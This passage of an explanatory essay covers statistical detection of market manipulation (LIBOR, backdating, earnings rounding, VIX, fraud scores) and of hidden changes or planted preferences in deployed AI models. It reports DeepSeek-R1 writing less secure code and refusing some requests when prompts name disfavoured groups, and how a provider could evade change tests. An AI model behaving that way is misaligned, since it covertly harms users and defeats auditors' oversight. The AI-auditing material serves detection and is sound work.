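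The constant rate has an innocent explanation, because the Federal Reserve held its target at 5.25% from June 2006 to September 2007. The near-identical quotes are harder to explain, since the banks carried different levels of risk. But Abrantes-Metz said in an *Economist* article, quoted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Rosa Abrantes-Metz on the alleged manipulation of LIBOR* (2012), that this was not conclusive proof. The four co-authors had also compared one-month dollar LIBOR with other short-term borrowing rates. The published version of their paper, *Libor manipulation?* (2012), reported some anomalous quotes from individual banks but concluded that the evidence was inconsistent with a material manipulation of the rate. Abrantes-Metz and Metz add that banks might submit matching quotes independently, through tacit collusion, which is legal, or through an explicit agreement, which is not. They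 hold that market data alone can never conclusively prove illegal behaviour.

Investigators found that proof in messages. Barclays was fined $450 million in June 2012 for trying to move LIBOR both up and down over at least four years. In an exchange reproduced in McGraw Hill's *The LIBOR scandal*, a trader asked for the three-month rate to be as high as possible that day. The employee who submitted the bank's quotes offered 5.37, and the trader replied that 5.36 would be fine.

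A comparison of average rates could hardly have caught this manipulation. If one of the eight averaged quotes rises by a hundredth of a percentage point, LIBOR rises by an eighth of that. On a $10 billion position, that change would be worth about $31,000 over three months. This is enough to tempt a trader, but the change in the rate would be too small to notice among ordinary movements in interest rates. The effects of traders' requests for higher quotes on some days and lower quotes on others would also largely cancel out in the average.

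A later study, *Financial Market Misconduct and Public Enforcement*, searched quotes from 2001 to 2012 for signs that banks were profiting from their own LIBOR-related positions. The evidence was stronger for banks that regulators eventually punished, and it disappeared for all banks after investigations began in 2010. Knowing what each bank stood to gain made it possible to find manipulation too small to see in the benchmark itself.

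### The same firm at other times

An executive's stock option usually gives the right to buy shares at the market price on the day of the grant, so the option is worth more if the price that day is low. Erik Lie's *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (2005) compared companies' share prices just before and just after their reported grant dates. For unscheduled grants, returns were abnormally low beforehand and abnormally high afterwards, so the typical grant fell near the bottom of a dip in the share price.

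Executives could have produced this pattern without falsifying anything, by awarding options when they expected good news about the company. Lie tested this explanation by splitting each stock's return into the part predicted from movements in the whole market and the part specific to the company. The market part also dipped before the grants and rose after them, and knowing that a company is about to announce good results doesn't let an executive predict a rise in the whole market. Lie concluded that companies must have chosen at least some of the dates afterwards by looking back for a day when the price was low, a practice called backdating.

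Randall Heron and Lie then used a change in the law to test for backdating in *Does Backdating Explain the Stock Price Pattern Around Executive Stock Option Grants?* (2007). From 29 August 2002, the SEC required companies to report grants within two business days, which left little time to pick a favourable past date. The dip and recovery in share prices around grants became much weaker after that. The pattern vanished where companies reported within a day of the grant. It persisted among grants reported later and tended to grow with the delay, which skilful forecasting would not explain.

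After the *Wall Street Journal* published its own analysis of suspicious grant dates in 2006, the SEC was soon investigating more than a hundred companies. If a company picked grant dates at random, the chance of hitting the lowest price in a 20-day window would be 1 in 20 for a single grant and 1 in 64 million for six in a row to one executive. Most executives had less extreme records, and for them investigators needed minutes, e-mails and other documents showing when the company had actually decided on the grants.

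### A mathematical regularity

American companies report earnings per share to the nearest cent. AlixPartners' *Four is the loneliest number* gives the example of a company that must report 22 cents if it calculates earnings of 22.4 cents, but can report 23 if it calculates 22.5. With 10 million shares, the extra 0.1 cent per share amounts to $10,000 of profit. A small change in an estimate, such as the amount set aside for bad debts, would be enough to add it.

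If nobody adjusted quarterly results, each digit should appear in the tenths-of-a-cent place about 10% of the time. Nadya Malenko and Joseph Grundfest found too few 4s. Crossing Wall Street's *Wall Street Loves to Round Up*, a blog post quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in an early version of the study, 4 appeared only 8.5% of the time in nearly 489,000 quarterly results from 1980 to 2006. The digits 2 and 3 were also too rare, and all the others were too common. According to the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer, 4s were still strikingly scarce in a later version, which covered 951,612 quarterly reports from 25,189 companies up to 2013.

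In the early sample, the expected number of 4s is about 48,900, with a standard deviation of about 210. The actual number was more than 7,300 lower, or 35 standard deviations. A single company provides far less evidence. An honest company has about a 1.5% chance of reporting for ten years without a 4, so around 370 of 25,000 honest companies would have this suspicious-looking record.

In *Quadrophobia* (2022), Malenko, Grundfest and Yao Shen therefore tested whether the pattern was linked to anything else. A company's history of missing 4s predicted later restatements of its accounts, SEC enforcement actions and class actions by shareholders. The shortage was especially strong when rounding up would let the company meet analysts' forecasts. It was also greater where a company expected to break the terms of its loans and where executives' pay depended more closely on the share price. Honest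 rounding errors would not be expected to vary with how executives are paid.

The law firm Davis Polk noted press reports that the SEC was investigating strategic rounding. In September 2020 the SEC announced the first settlements from its EPS Initiative, which used data analysis to look for managed earnings. The flooring maker Interface paid $5 million and the bank Fulton Financial paid $1.5 million. Rollins, a pest control company, paid $8 million in 2022 after the SEC found that it had reduced its accounting reserves by enough to round earnings up to the next cent. Interface and Rollins had made accounting adjustments without proper support, and investigators could establish those violations only from the companies' own records.

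A mathematical baseline is useful because manipulators cannot contaminate it. However many companies round up, the expected frequency of each digit without manipulation is still one in ten. But few quantities in finance have a known distribution like this, and the digit test would miss a company that inflated its profits by millions without caring about the last digit.

### Where manipulation would pay

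The VIX index measures how much investors expect the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, to fluctuate over the next 30 days. The Chicago exchange Cboe calculates it from the prices of options on the S&P 500. A put option pays out if the S&P falls below a set level, called the strike, and a call option pays out if the S&P rises above its strike. The VIX formula uses only out-of-the-money options, which are those that would pay nothing at the current level of the S&P.

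Traders can bet on the VIX through futures and options. These contracts pay out according to a special value of the index, which Cboe calculates from trades in S&P 500 options during a thirty-minute opening session on each expiry day. Griffin and Shams (2018), in *Manipulation in the VIX?*, asked whether somebody was moving that value. Many of the options in the formula trade so thinly that a modest order can change their price, while the futures market is far larger. A trader with a big position in VIX futures could therefore overpay for a few S&P 500 options and gain more on the futures than they lost on the options.

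Griffin and Shams needed only the formula, which determines how much each option affects the payout. They did not need to know how such a trader would split his orders, hide his identity or time his purchases. Their method is an incentive contrast, which compares places where manipulation would be profitable with otherwise similar places where it would not.

The square of the VIX weights each option's price in proportion to ΔK / K², where K is the strike and ΔK is half the distance between the strikes on either side. Options with low strikes therefore count for more, and the weight jumps wherever the spacing of strikes changes. For example, if the S&P stands at 2,400 and the exchange lists puts every 25 points up to 1,500 and every 5 points above that, a put just above 1,500 has about a fifth of the weight of one just below it.

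| Put option, by strike | ΔK | Weight, relative to the 1,505 put |
|---|---|---|
| 1,475 | 25 | 5.2 |
| 1,500 | 15 | 3.0 |
| 1,505 | 5 | 1 |
| 2,500 (in the money) | not in the formula | 0 |

The 1,475 and 1,505 puts offer nearly the same protection against a crash, but a given change in the price of the 1,475 put moves the VIX five times as much as the same change in the 1,505 put. A difference in their trading volume at settlement is therefore hard to explain by a general demand for protection.

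Another comparison is between ordinary mornings and settlement mornings. Suppose that on an ordinary morning traders buy 1,000 contracts of an option in the formula and 1,000 of one outside it, and that on settlement mornings they buy 5,000 and 1,100. The 100 extra contracts outside the formula reflect that settlement days are busier in general. Subtracting them from the increase of 4,000 in the other option leaves 3,900 contracts that somebody bought only when and where they would affect the payout.

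Griffin and Shams found that trading volume spiked at settlement in the out-of-the-money options included in the VIX, but not in those excluded from it. The spikes were larger for options with greater weight in the index, including at points where the formula makes the weight jump.

The most serious innocent explanation is that traders were replacing expiring VIX futures. A trader who wants to keep a similar position may naturally buy the options that make up the index, in the proportions set by the index's formula. Cboe offered this explanation, according to BloombergQuint's *Is the VIX Being Gamed?*. Cboe's chairman and president also defended the index in an open letter in April 2018, as reported by CAIA (2018), an association of investment professionals. An incentive contrast shows that people are responding to the formula, but hedgers have as much reason to do so as manipulators.

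Griffin and Shams looked for places where hedging and manipulation would leave different traces. They compared puts with calls and examined open interest, the number of contracts outstanding, around settlement. They also studied a similar volatility contract in Europe with a different settlement procedure. Its holders might also want to replace expiring positions, but they could not move the payout in the same way. Griffin and Shams concluded that the results were consistent with manipulation, but not with hedging or with traders gathering at a time when others were trading, though they did not identify a manipulator.

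Saha, Malkiel and Rinaudo (2018), in *Has the VIX Been Manipulated?*, used a different baseline, the index's own past, and reached the opposite conclusion. They modelled the daily closing VIX from 1998 to 2007 using the recent volatility and returns of the S&P 500, then used the model to predict the index from January 2008 to April 2018, the period of the alleged manipulation. The model's errors were no larger in the later period. The 234 expiry days also contained no more unusual values than the 12 or so expected by chance at the usual 5% level.

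This is weak evidence about the settlement. The special value comes from the opening session, hours before the closing VIX, and Saha and colleagues state that they did not test for an effect that lasted only part of the day. They also subtracted each period's average from the index before comparing the model's errors in the two periods, so the comparison would miss a constant distortion after 2008. The model explained about 74% of the variation in an index whose standard deviation over the two decades was 8.6 points, so a distortion of a point or two would be lost in its errors even if it lasted until the close. They do report a separate test of the settlement prices themselves, which found nothing artificial.

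Saha and colleagues left the previous day's VIX out of their model because a manipulated value yesterday would make a manipulated value today look normal. Including it would have raised the model's explanatory power from 74% to 96%, but could have made the model worse at detecting manipulation.

No court has decided whether anybody manipulated the VIX index. Investors sued Cboe, but in July 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because they had not adequately alleged an intent to deceive. Shearman & Sterling's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Exchange Act Claim* (2022) reports that the court left any remedy to regulators and the industry's own disciplinary body. In January 2026 the same court upheld the dismissal of two suits against banks because one plaintiff had sued too late and the other had not adequately alleged an injury, according to Bloomberg Law's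 *Morgan Stanley, Barclays Duck Appeal Over VIX Manipulation Claim* (2026).

The contrast also depends on knowing what determines the payout. Griffin and Shams could read this from a published formula, but without one an investigator must guess who benefits.

### A baseline learned from prosecuted cases

Statisticians can study prosecuted cases to learn what manipulators' trades had in common. In *Measuring closing price manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2007) studied 160 instances of marking the close on four US and Canadian exchanges, drawn from six legal cases. They combined four measurements into an index: the rise in price at the end of the day, how far the price fell back by 11 o'clock the next morning, the frequency of trades late in the day, and the spread at the close.

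These measurements depend on the window used. In a stock that usually trades every five minutes, one extra trade by a manipulator raises the trading frequency by 50% over the last ten minutes but by only 17% over the last half hour. In a stock that hardly trades, the crucial purchase may come more than an hour before the close. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš therefore measured each stock-day over short periods and over the last few trades, and took the larger value.

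A 2% jump at the close is more unusual in a quiet stock than in a volatile one, so Comerton-Forde and Putniņš compared each measurement with the same stock's values on 42 earlier trading days. They subtracted the number of days with higher values from the number with lower values and halved the result, which gives a score between −21 and +21. A late price rise bigger than on 40 of the 42 days and smaller than on the other two scores 19. They then subtracted the median score of the other stocks on the exchange that day, so that a busy quarter-end would not make every stock look suspicious. The 42 days end a month before the day being examined, so manipulation would have to continue for a month before it began to enter the baseline.

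They estimated the weights by comparing the 160 manipulated stock-days with 231,896 others from the same exchanges and dates. With P as the probability of manipulation and the scores rescaled, the formula is:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = −7.7 + 4.4 × return + 3.9 × reversal + 9.0 × frequency + 2.1 × spread

A burst of late trades therefore counts for about twice as much as an equally unusual jump in price.

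To test the index, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimated it on three of the exchanges and applied it to the fourth. A manipulated stock-day scored higher than an unmanipulated one about 82% of the time, and results were similar when they estimated the index on one period and tested it on another. At one possible threshold, the index flagged 79% of the manipulated stock-days and 22% of the others. If about 1.1% of stock-days are manipulated, as they later estimated, only about one alert in 26 at that threshold would be correct. They expected a regulator to start with the highest scores and work down as far as its staff allowed.

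Prosecuted cases may be unusually blatant, which would make the index good at finding only clumsy manipulators. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš removed the five largest price rises from each legal case, reasoning that these had triggered the investigations and that investigators had found the rest only by going through the trader's records. In the remaining 130 instances, the abnormal rise was smaller (0.9% instead of 1.4%) but still clear, and late trading was as frequent as before. This makes the index more credible for other trades by the same kind of person, but it can't show how traders who have never been caught behave.

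The cases also included a real example of a contaminated baseline. Some manipulators had pushed up a stock on several days in a row. In the earlier period used to represent normal trading, those stocks already typically rose 2.0% late in the day, compared with 0.4% for similar stocks on the days of the manipulation. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš suspected that the earlier period included manipulation nobody had prosecuted. The known manipulation's effect was 1.3% measured against the stocks' own history and 2.5% measured against the similar stocks.

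All 160 instances were attempts to push the price up, because the searches found no prosecutions for pushing it down. Some of the attempts failed. A trader who drove a closing price down would get a low score for return, which would make the index less likely to indicate manipulation. A baseline learned from known cases can generalise to new stocks, exchanges and years, but it may count the signs of a new kind of scheme as evidence against manipulation.

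### Patterns chosen afterwards and results never published

Chance is not a serious explanation for the result of the largest of these studies, even allowing for how many patterns an economist could have searched for. Anybody who searches enough fractions, digits, times of day and days of the month will find something odd, and can choose what to write about after seeing the results. A search through 166 million combinations of features requires a threshold of about 6.2 standard deviations, and the shortage of 4s was 35. Quarterly results from one company are not fully independent, but if that made the true standard deviation five times larger, the shortage would still be 7 standard deviations.

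The greater risk is choosing the explanation after seeing the pattern, when it is easy to think of a motive that fits. A large sample makes the pattern more certain without making the motive any more likely. The best protection is an event that should affect manipulators and honest people differently. The 2002 reporting rule was such an event for stock options, because it removed the opportunity to backdate while leaving executives free to time their awards. Newspaper coverage provided a weaker test for NASDAQ spreads, since honest dealers may also change their habits when reporters are watching. Griffin and Shams had no comparable event in their VIX study, so they had to rely on comparisons between contracts.

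Publication adds another kind of selection, because an economist who compares two markets and finds no difference has little to publish. The known studies are therefore mostly the ones that found something. The published exceptions do little to correct this. Saha and colleagues were responding to a well-known accusation, and the first LIBOR screens found no material manipulation of the rate before investigators uncovered years of attempts. Without a count of the searches that found nothing, nobody can tell from these studies how often such a search would succeed or how much manipulation a clean result would have missed.

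## Statistical comparisons applied to deployed models

Outsiders who test a deployed AI model can design their own comparisons, whereas economists who study past markets are limited to the trades people made. Some testers send prompts that differ in one detail, such as who would benefit from the answer. Others send the same prompts at different times or to different providers to check whether the model behind a service has changed.

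### Changing who benefits

Matched prompts are requests that differ only in who stands to gain or lose, so comparing a model's responses to them follows the same logic as the incentive contrast in the VIX study. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) used matched prompts to test DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with publicly available weights. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories and varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. CrowdStrike told R1 in one version that it was writing code for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan, and in another that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. These details had no bearing on the tasks. Each model in the study received 30,250 prompts, because CrowdStrike ran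 every combination of the 50 tasks and 121 system prompts five times.

A second model graded the security of the code. A person also graded 85 of the answers as a check, and on those the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added details, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for the control system in Tibet.

CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the comparison alone is weak evidence. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so if the answers were independent, the gap of 8.2 percentage points is about 2.2 standard deviations. Chance would produce one or two increases of that size among 120 comparisons with the baseline. The broader finding is more persuasive. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement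 banned in China. The list of details and the total of 121 versions suggest that each of these terms appeared in 12 versions, or 3,000 answers. A gap of 8.2 points between two groups of that size would be more than seven standard deviations. However, CrowdStrike does not give the rate for each term, explain how it allowed for multiple comparisons, or say whether the judge could see the political terms, which might have led it to grade the same code differently.

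R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it wrote out a detailed plan for the code in its reasoning and then declined to help. CrowdStrike had run the public weights directly, so a filter in DeepSeek's app could not have caused the refusals.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train R1 to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training a model to comply could have taught it to associate the groups with bad things in general. The insecure code would then be an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training changes a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to settle the question. Anyone could repeat the experiment on the public weights, but nobody seems to have published an independent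 replication.

Political bias was fairly easy to anticipate in this case, as CrowdStrike acknowledges. Choosing the right detail to vary is usually harder than collecting enough answers. For example, the hypothetical shopping assistant recommends one brand to 10% of hospital buyers and 2% of everyone else. About 150 answers for each kind of buyer would separate the two rates by three standard deviations. But a tester who varied the buyer's country and never mentioned a hospital would find nothing, however many answers they collected. Prompts randomly sampled from real traffic would include some from hospital buyers, but the tester would need about 1.5 million prompts to get 150 of those.

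### Measuring political slant

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has measured political slant in Chinese models. According to NIST, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American reference models. The absolute rates were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that on one dataset DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

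Testing a model in several languages can reveal a slant that a test in English would mostly miss. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, was about as heavily censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. The difference may not be deliberate, because a model also learns from different texts in each language.

Changing the country in a question helps to identify what activates a model's slant. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the European think tank CEIAS, describes an experiment in which Chinese models answered questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to Chinese official messaging in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Sometimes the answer left out the country the question was about.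 A tester who asked only about China would have concluded that mentioning China activates the slant, when the topic alone is enough.

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, written for the evaluation company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) asked models hundreds of sensitive questions while simultaneously varying the language, the information about the user, and whether the model had the software that lets it act as an agent. He scored the answers from −1 for the least pro-China to +1 for the most. Some Chinese models criticised the government readily, and GLM-5.3 Flash answered "yes" when he asked whether China violates human rights.

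An absolute score like this depends on what the tester considers neutral. Ozerov counts an answer as leaning towards China if, among other things, it describes the government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. Matched prompts partly avoid this problem, though the two names being compared may deserve different treatment.

CAISI's later evaluations have focused on other subjects. It tested DeepSeek V4 on nine capability benchmarks in five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics, and set out to assess the capabilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In all of the slant studies, the testers also knew the likely beneficiary in advance because China publishes its rules on AI content. Testers would not have that starting point if the principal were covert.

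### Comparing a service with a reference

A change test compares a model's current outputs with a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or a record of its earlier outputs. The test does not require guessing who would benefit from manipulation.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, examined whether companies offering Meta's open Llama models were really serving the weights that Meta had released. Their test sends the same prompts to the company and to a trusted copy. It then measures how similar two answers to a prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same token, a word or part of a word. The distance between the two sources is:

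distance = similarity within the trusted answers + similarity within the company's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 20 of 50 positions on average. The distance is zero if answers from different sources also match at 20 positions, and 10 if they match at only 15. To see what distances chance can produce, a tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the distance each time.

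In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the median statistical power was 77.4% at a 5% false positive rate. The alterations included watermarking the text and storing the weights at lower precision to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one model, in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, compared with fewer than one expected by chance at a 1% false positive rate. Some endpoints differed from Meta's weights as much as a different model would. Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies in the study, and its endpoints all passed. The researchers did not share the results with the companies before publication.

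In a laboratory experiment, they further trained a Llama model on 1,000 examples, which in one case were computer code, and then asked it to continue passages from Wikipedia. After a single pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. Training on one subject can therefore affect a model's output on unrelated subjects, so a change test might detect a planted preference about hospital purchases even if none of its prompts mention a hospital.

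*Model Equality Testing* works less well in some other settings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's recall on smaller models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, roughly what chance would produce at a 5% false positive rate. The distance between two honest services running the same model on different software could also be quite large.

### Cheap continuous checks

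*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that sends only the letter "x" and requests one token of reply. Some services also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages them for each token within two sets of requests and then takes the average absolute difference between the sets. In the laboratory, an altered model produced a larger difference than an unaltered one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for the test by Gao and colleagues. The log probability test could detect a single step of further training.

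The test had more trouble with LoRA, a training method that adjusts a model through a small set of extra parameters. In one small model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one step of ordinary training, so someone who plants a preference this way may be harder to catch. The test also needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned them.

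The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* requires only the model's replies. At the lowest randomness setting, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the reply can begin with either. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie. The tester sends random prompts three times each to find ones whose first token varies, records 50 replies to each of five such prompts, and collects three new replies per prompt at every later check.

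When a model is equally likely to give either of two replies to a prompt, three replies will all match a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed, so the result from one prompt at one check is weak evidence of a change. In a trial on 53 endpoints, researchers averaged the results across prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They found changes at eight endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

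### Testing a behaviour

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares the old and new models' scores for a chosen behaviour, such as how toxic each answer is, rather than looking for any change at all. In the test, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each new pair of scores, using a small neural network that has learned from earlier pairs how the two models differ. If the models behave alike, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check the total after every prompt and raise an alarm when it reaches $20, while keeping the chance of a false alarm over the whole run to at most 5%. If the bets earn 3% per prompt, the total reaches $20 after about 100 prompts.

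Richter and colleagues trained three models further to remove their safety behaviour. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 almost 80% of the time. An auditor can also set a tolerance, which reduces the gambler's winnings at every step so that small changes do not raise an alarm.

Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors. On ordinary traffic, for example, the shopping assistant's planted preference would raise the favoured brand's share only from 2% to 2.0008%.

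### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers run the same model with different randomness settings, default system prompts and penalties for repeating words, and they rarely document these choices. A test that flags every difference will wrongly flag some of them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a test that defines in advance which variations are legitimate.

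The method uses a trusted copy of the model to measure how surprising each answer is relative to the copy's normal output. It adjusts for the overall level of randomness across all the answers, then counts those that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. It sets the limit on this count by running the same procedure on 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and taking the strictest threshold that any of them requires. On 26 honest endpoints, the false positive rate was at most 6.9%.

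The test was designed to catch companies that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. When a different model answered 10% of 200 requests, the test's recall was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same allowance for legitimate variation, an adapted version of the test by Gao and colleagues caught none of the substitutions. A test described in *DiFR* (2025), which ranks a provider's output against about 100 answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model, also caught none.

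The results depended strongly on which configurations were treated as legitimate. When Mei and colleagues left out the repetition penalties, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits in one setting. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. With long answers, the test rarely detected the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's platform. Recall was at most 7% even when the old model answered a quarter of the requests. A secretly retrained copy could be even closer to the original, so this test might well miss it.

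The table compares the tests by cost and by protection against false alarms. The yearly costs assume hourly checks at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Test | Data per check | Limit on false alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | About 250 answers from each source | 1% per endpoint in the audit of Llama providers | Under $1 per audit |
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | One token an hour, compared across two 24-hour windows | No formal guarantee in live use | $0.14 a year |
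| *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* | 15 tokens | A bound that shrinks exponentially with more replies | $2.20 a year |
| Richter and colleagues | Often hundreds of answers from each model | 5% over the whole run | Varies with the model and the scoring method |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 answers | 5% for each legitimate configuration | Under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor |

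### Explaining an alarm

The checks are cheap to run, but somebody has to investigate the alarms. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports 37 suspected changes, or almost one per endpoint per year. At least one probably affected only the way the service converted tokens into text. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Nobody outside these companies can tell how many of the alarms ordinary maintenance caused.

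Matched prompts could help an auditor separate alarms caused by ordinary updates from alarms that may indicate manipulation. The auditor could store a model's answers to questions about many brands, politicians and countries, and ask the same questions again after each alarm. An ordinary update might change all the answers in similar ways. If only the answers about one politician became more favorable, the auditor would have a specific change to investigate.

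*R1dacted* (2025) made a rough comparison between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that had contributed to R1's training. It gave V3 10,030 prompts that R1 tended to censor, and V3 censored only about 13% of them. This suggests that much of the censorship entered after V3, but the comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers selected the prompts based on R1's responses. An auditor should therefore choose the prompts before seeing how either version responds.

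Change tests also depend on what the auditor can access. A test of a company's programming interface would miss a system prompt that exists only in its consumer app. A company could recognise the monitoring queries and answer them with the old model. It could also block them for ordinary reasons. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out single-token queries.

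A contaminated baseline would also defeat these tests. If Meta had planted a preference in Llama before release, every honest provider would reproduce it and pass the test by Gao and colleagues. Somebody inside a company could also add a preference during a scheduled update, so that people could attribute the resulting alarm to the update itself. Matched prompts can expose a preference in either case if the auditor varies the right detail, but the answers alone would not show whether anybody had intended it.

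## What fraud models catch, cost and miss

Forensic accountants have hundreds of exposed frauds to learn from, while auditors of AI models have almost no confirmed cases of planted preferences. Since the 1990s, researchers have used the exposed frauds to build models that score a company's published accounts for signs of manipulation. Other researchers have since worked out how often these fraud models are wrong and what the mistakes cost.

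### Scoring a company's accounts

The best-known score is the M-Score, which Daniel Beneish, an accounting professor at Indiana University, developed in the late 1990s. It combines eight ratios from a company's annual accounts. Seven of them compare this year with last year, so a value of 1 means no change. The eighth measures accruals, the part of reported profit that has not arrived as cash.

*Perspectives on Fraud Prediction Research* (Beneish, 2023) gives the ratios for several companies, including Satyam, an Indian outsourcing company that admitted in January 2009 to inflating its profits for years. The table shows the calculation for Satyam's 2007 accounts.

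| Ratio | What a high value may indicate | Weight | Satyam, 2007 | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid customer bills, in days of sales | Sales that never happened | 0.920 | 1.147 | 1.055 |
| Gross margin (last year ÷ this year) | Falling margins, a motive to cheat | 0.528 | 1.074 | 0.567 |
| Asset quality | Ordinary costs recorded as assets | 0.404 | 7.042 | 2.845 |
| Sales growth | Pressure to keep growing | 0.892 | 1.301 | 1.160 |
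| Depreciation rate (last year ÷ this year) | Slower write-downs of equipment | 0.115 | 1.293 | 0.149 |
| Selling and administrative costs | Rising overheads | −0.172 | 0.992 | −0.171 |
| Accruals ÷ total assets | Profit without cash | 4.679 | 0.059 | 0.276 |
| Liabilities ÷ total assets | More borrowing | −0.327 | 1.038 | −0.339 |

The last column adds up to 5.54. Subtracting a constant of 4.84 gives a score of 0.70, far above the cut-off of −1.78. About half of the total comes from asset quality, which measures the yearly change in the share of a company's assets that are neither short-term assets nor property and equipment. At Satyam this share had risen sevenfold.

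The model uses the bell curve to convert a score to a probability of manipulation. Satyam's score converts to 76%, but the cut-off converts to only about 4%. The M-Score therefore flags many companies that are probably innocent by its own estimate, much as Elkan's bank refuses large card payments that are probably legitimate.

A year later Satyam scored −1.84, just below the cut-off, although its accounts were still false. Most of the ratios measure change from the previous year, and that year's figures were already inflated. The M-Score also flagged the German payments company Wirecard on its 2017 accounts, three years before its shares collapsed. It missed the American telephone company WorldCom in 2001 and the British construction company Carillion in 2016. Carillion was waiting 131 days for customers to pay, up from 108 the year before, but most of its other ratios looked ordinary.

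The F-Score, which Patricia Dechow and colleagues published in 2011, works similarly. They fitted it to companies that the SEC had publicly accused of accounting misconduct. It gives a company's estimated risk as a multiple of the average, so a score of 2 means twice the average.

Other tests use a mathematical baseline, like the test for missing 4s in earnings per share. Under Benford's law, the first digit in many naturally occurring sets of numbers is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30.1% of the numbers start with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. Dan Amiram, Zahn Bozanic and Ethan Rouen measured how far the numbers in a company's financial statements depart from this pattern. According to Columbia Business School, the test is harder to evade than earlier methods because it has no specific relationship to a company's business model.

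Honest accounts also depart from Benford's law. In a set of accounts with 100 numbers, the law predicts that about 30 will start with 1, but the standard deviation is 4.6, so 23 or 37 would not be unusual. Accountants' legitimate judgements, such as how fast to write off a machine, can also change the digits.

### What a false alarm costs

*The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* (Beneish and Vorst, 2022) compared seven fraud prediction models, including the M-Score, the F-Score and models that use Benford's law, to see whether using them is worth the money. Many earlier comparisons had assumed that a false alarm costs as much as a missed fraud. Beneish and Vorst estimated the two costs in dollars, separately for auditors, investors and regulators.

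Their accounting covers only the companies that a model flags, because an unflagged company costs the user the same with or without the model. If a flagged company is fraudulent, the user saves what missing the fraud would have cost. If it is innocent, the user pays for the false alarm.

For auditors, the average benefit of catching a fraud was $156 million and the average cost of a false alarm was $1.2 million. Beneish applies these figures to accounts from 1979 to 2016, which contain about 310 fraudulent companies and 136,000 yearly observations of companies without fraud. A model with 70% recall and a 40% false positive rate catches 217 of the frauds and raises 54,400 false alarms, or about 250 for each fraud caught. The false alarms would cost auditors $65.3 billion, compared with a benefit of $33.9 billion from the frauds caught.

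At those average costs, an auditor breaks even at 130 false alarms per fraud. Reaching that ratio with recall still at 70% would require the false positive rate to fall from 40% to about 21%. The averages also overstate the models' value in a typical case, because a few enormous frauds account for much of the benefit. At the median benefit of $6.5 million and the median cost of $0.3 million, an auditor would break even at only about 22 false alarms per fraud.

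Beneish and Vorst found that even the best models raised more than 100 false alarms for each true one. All seven models cost auditors more than they saved, even when applied only to groups of companies where misreporting was especially likely. Newer models caught more frauds than the M-Score but also raised more false alarms.

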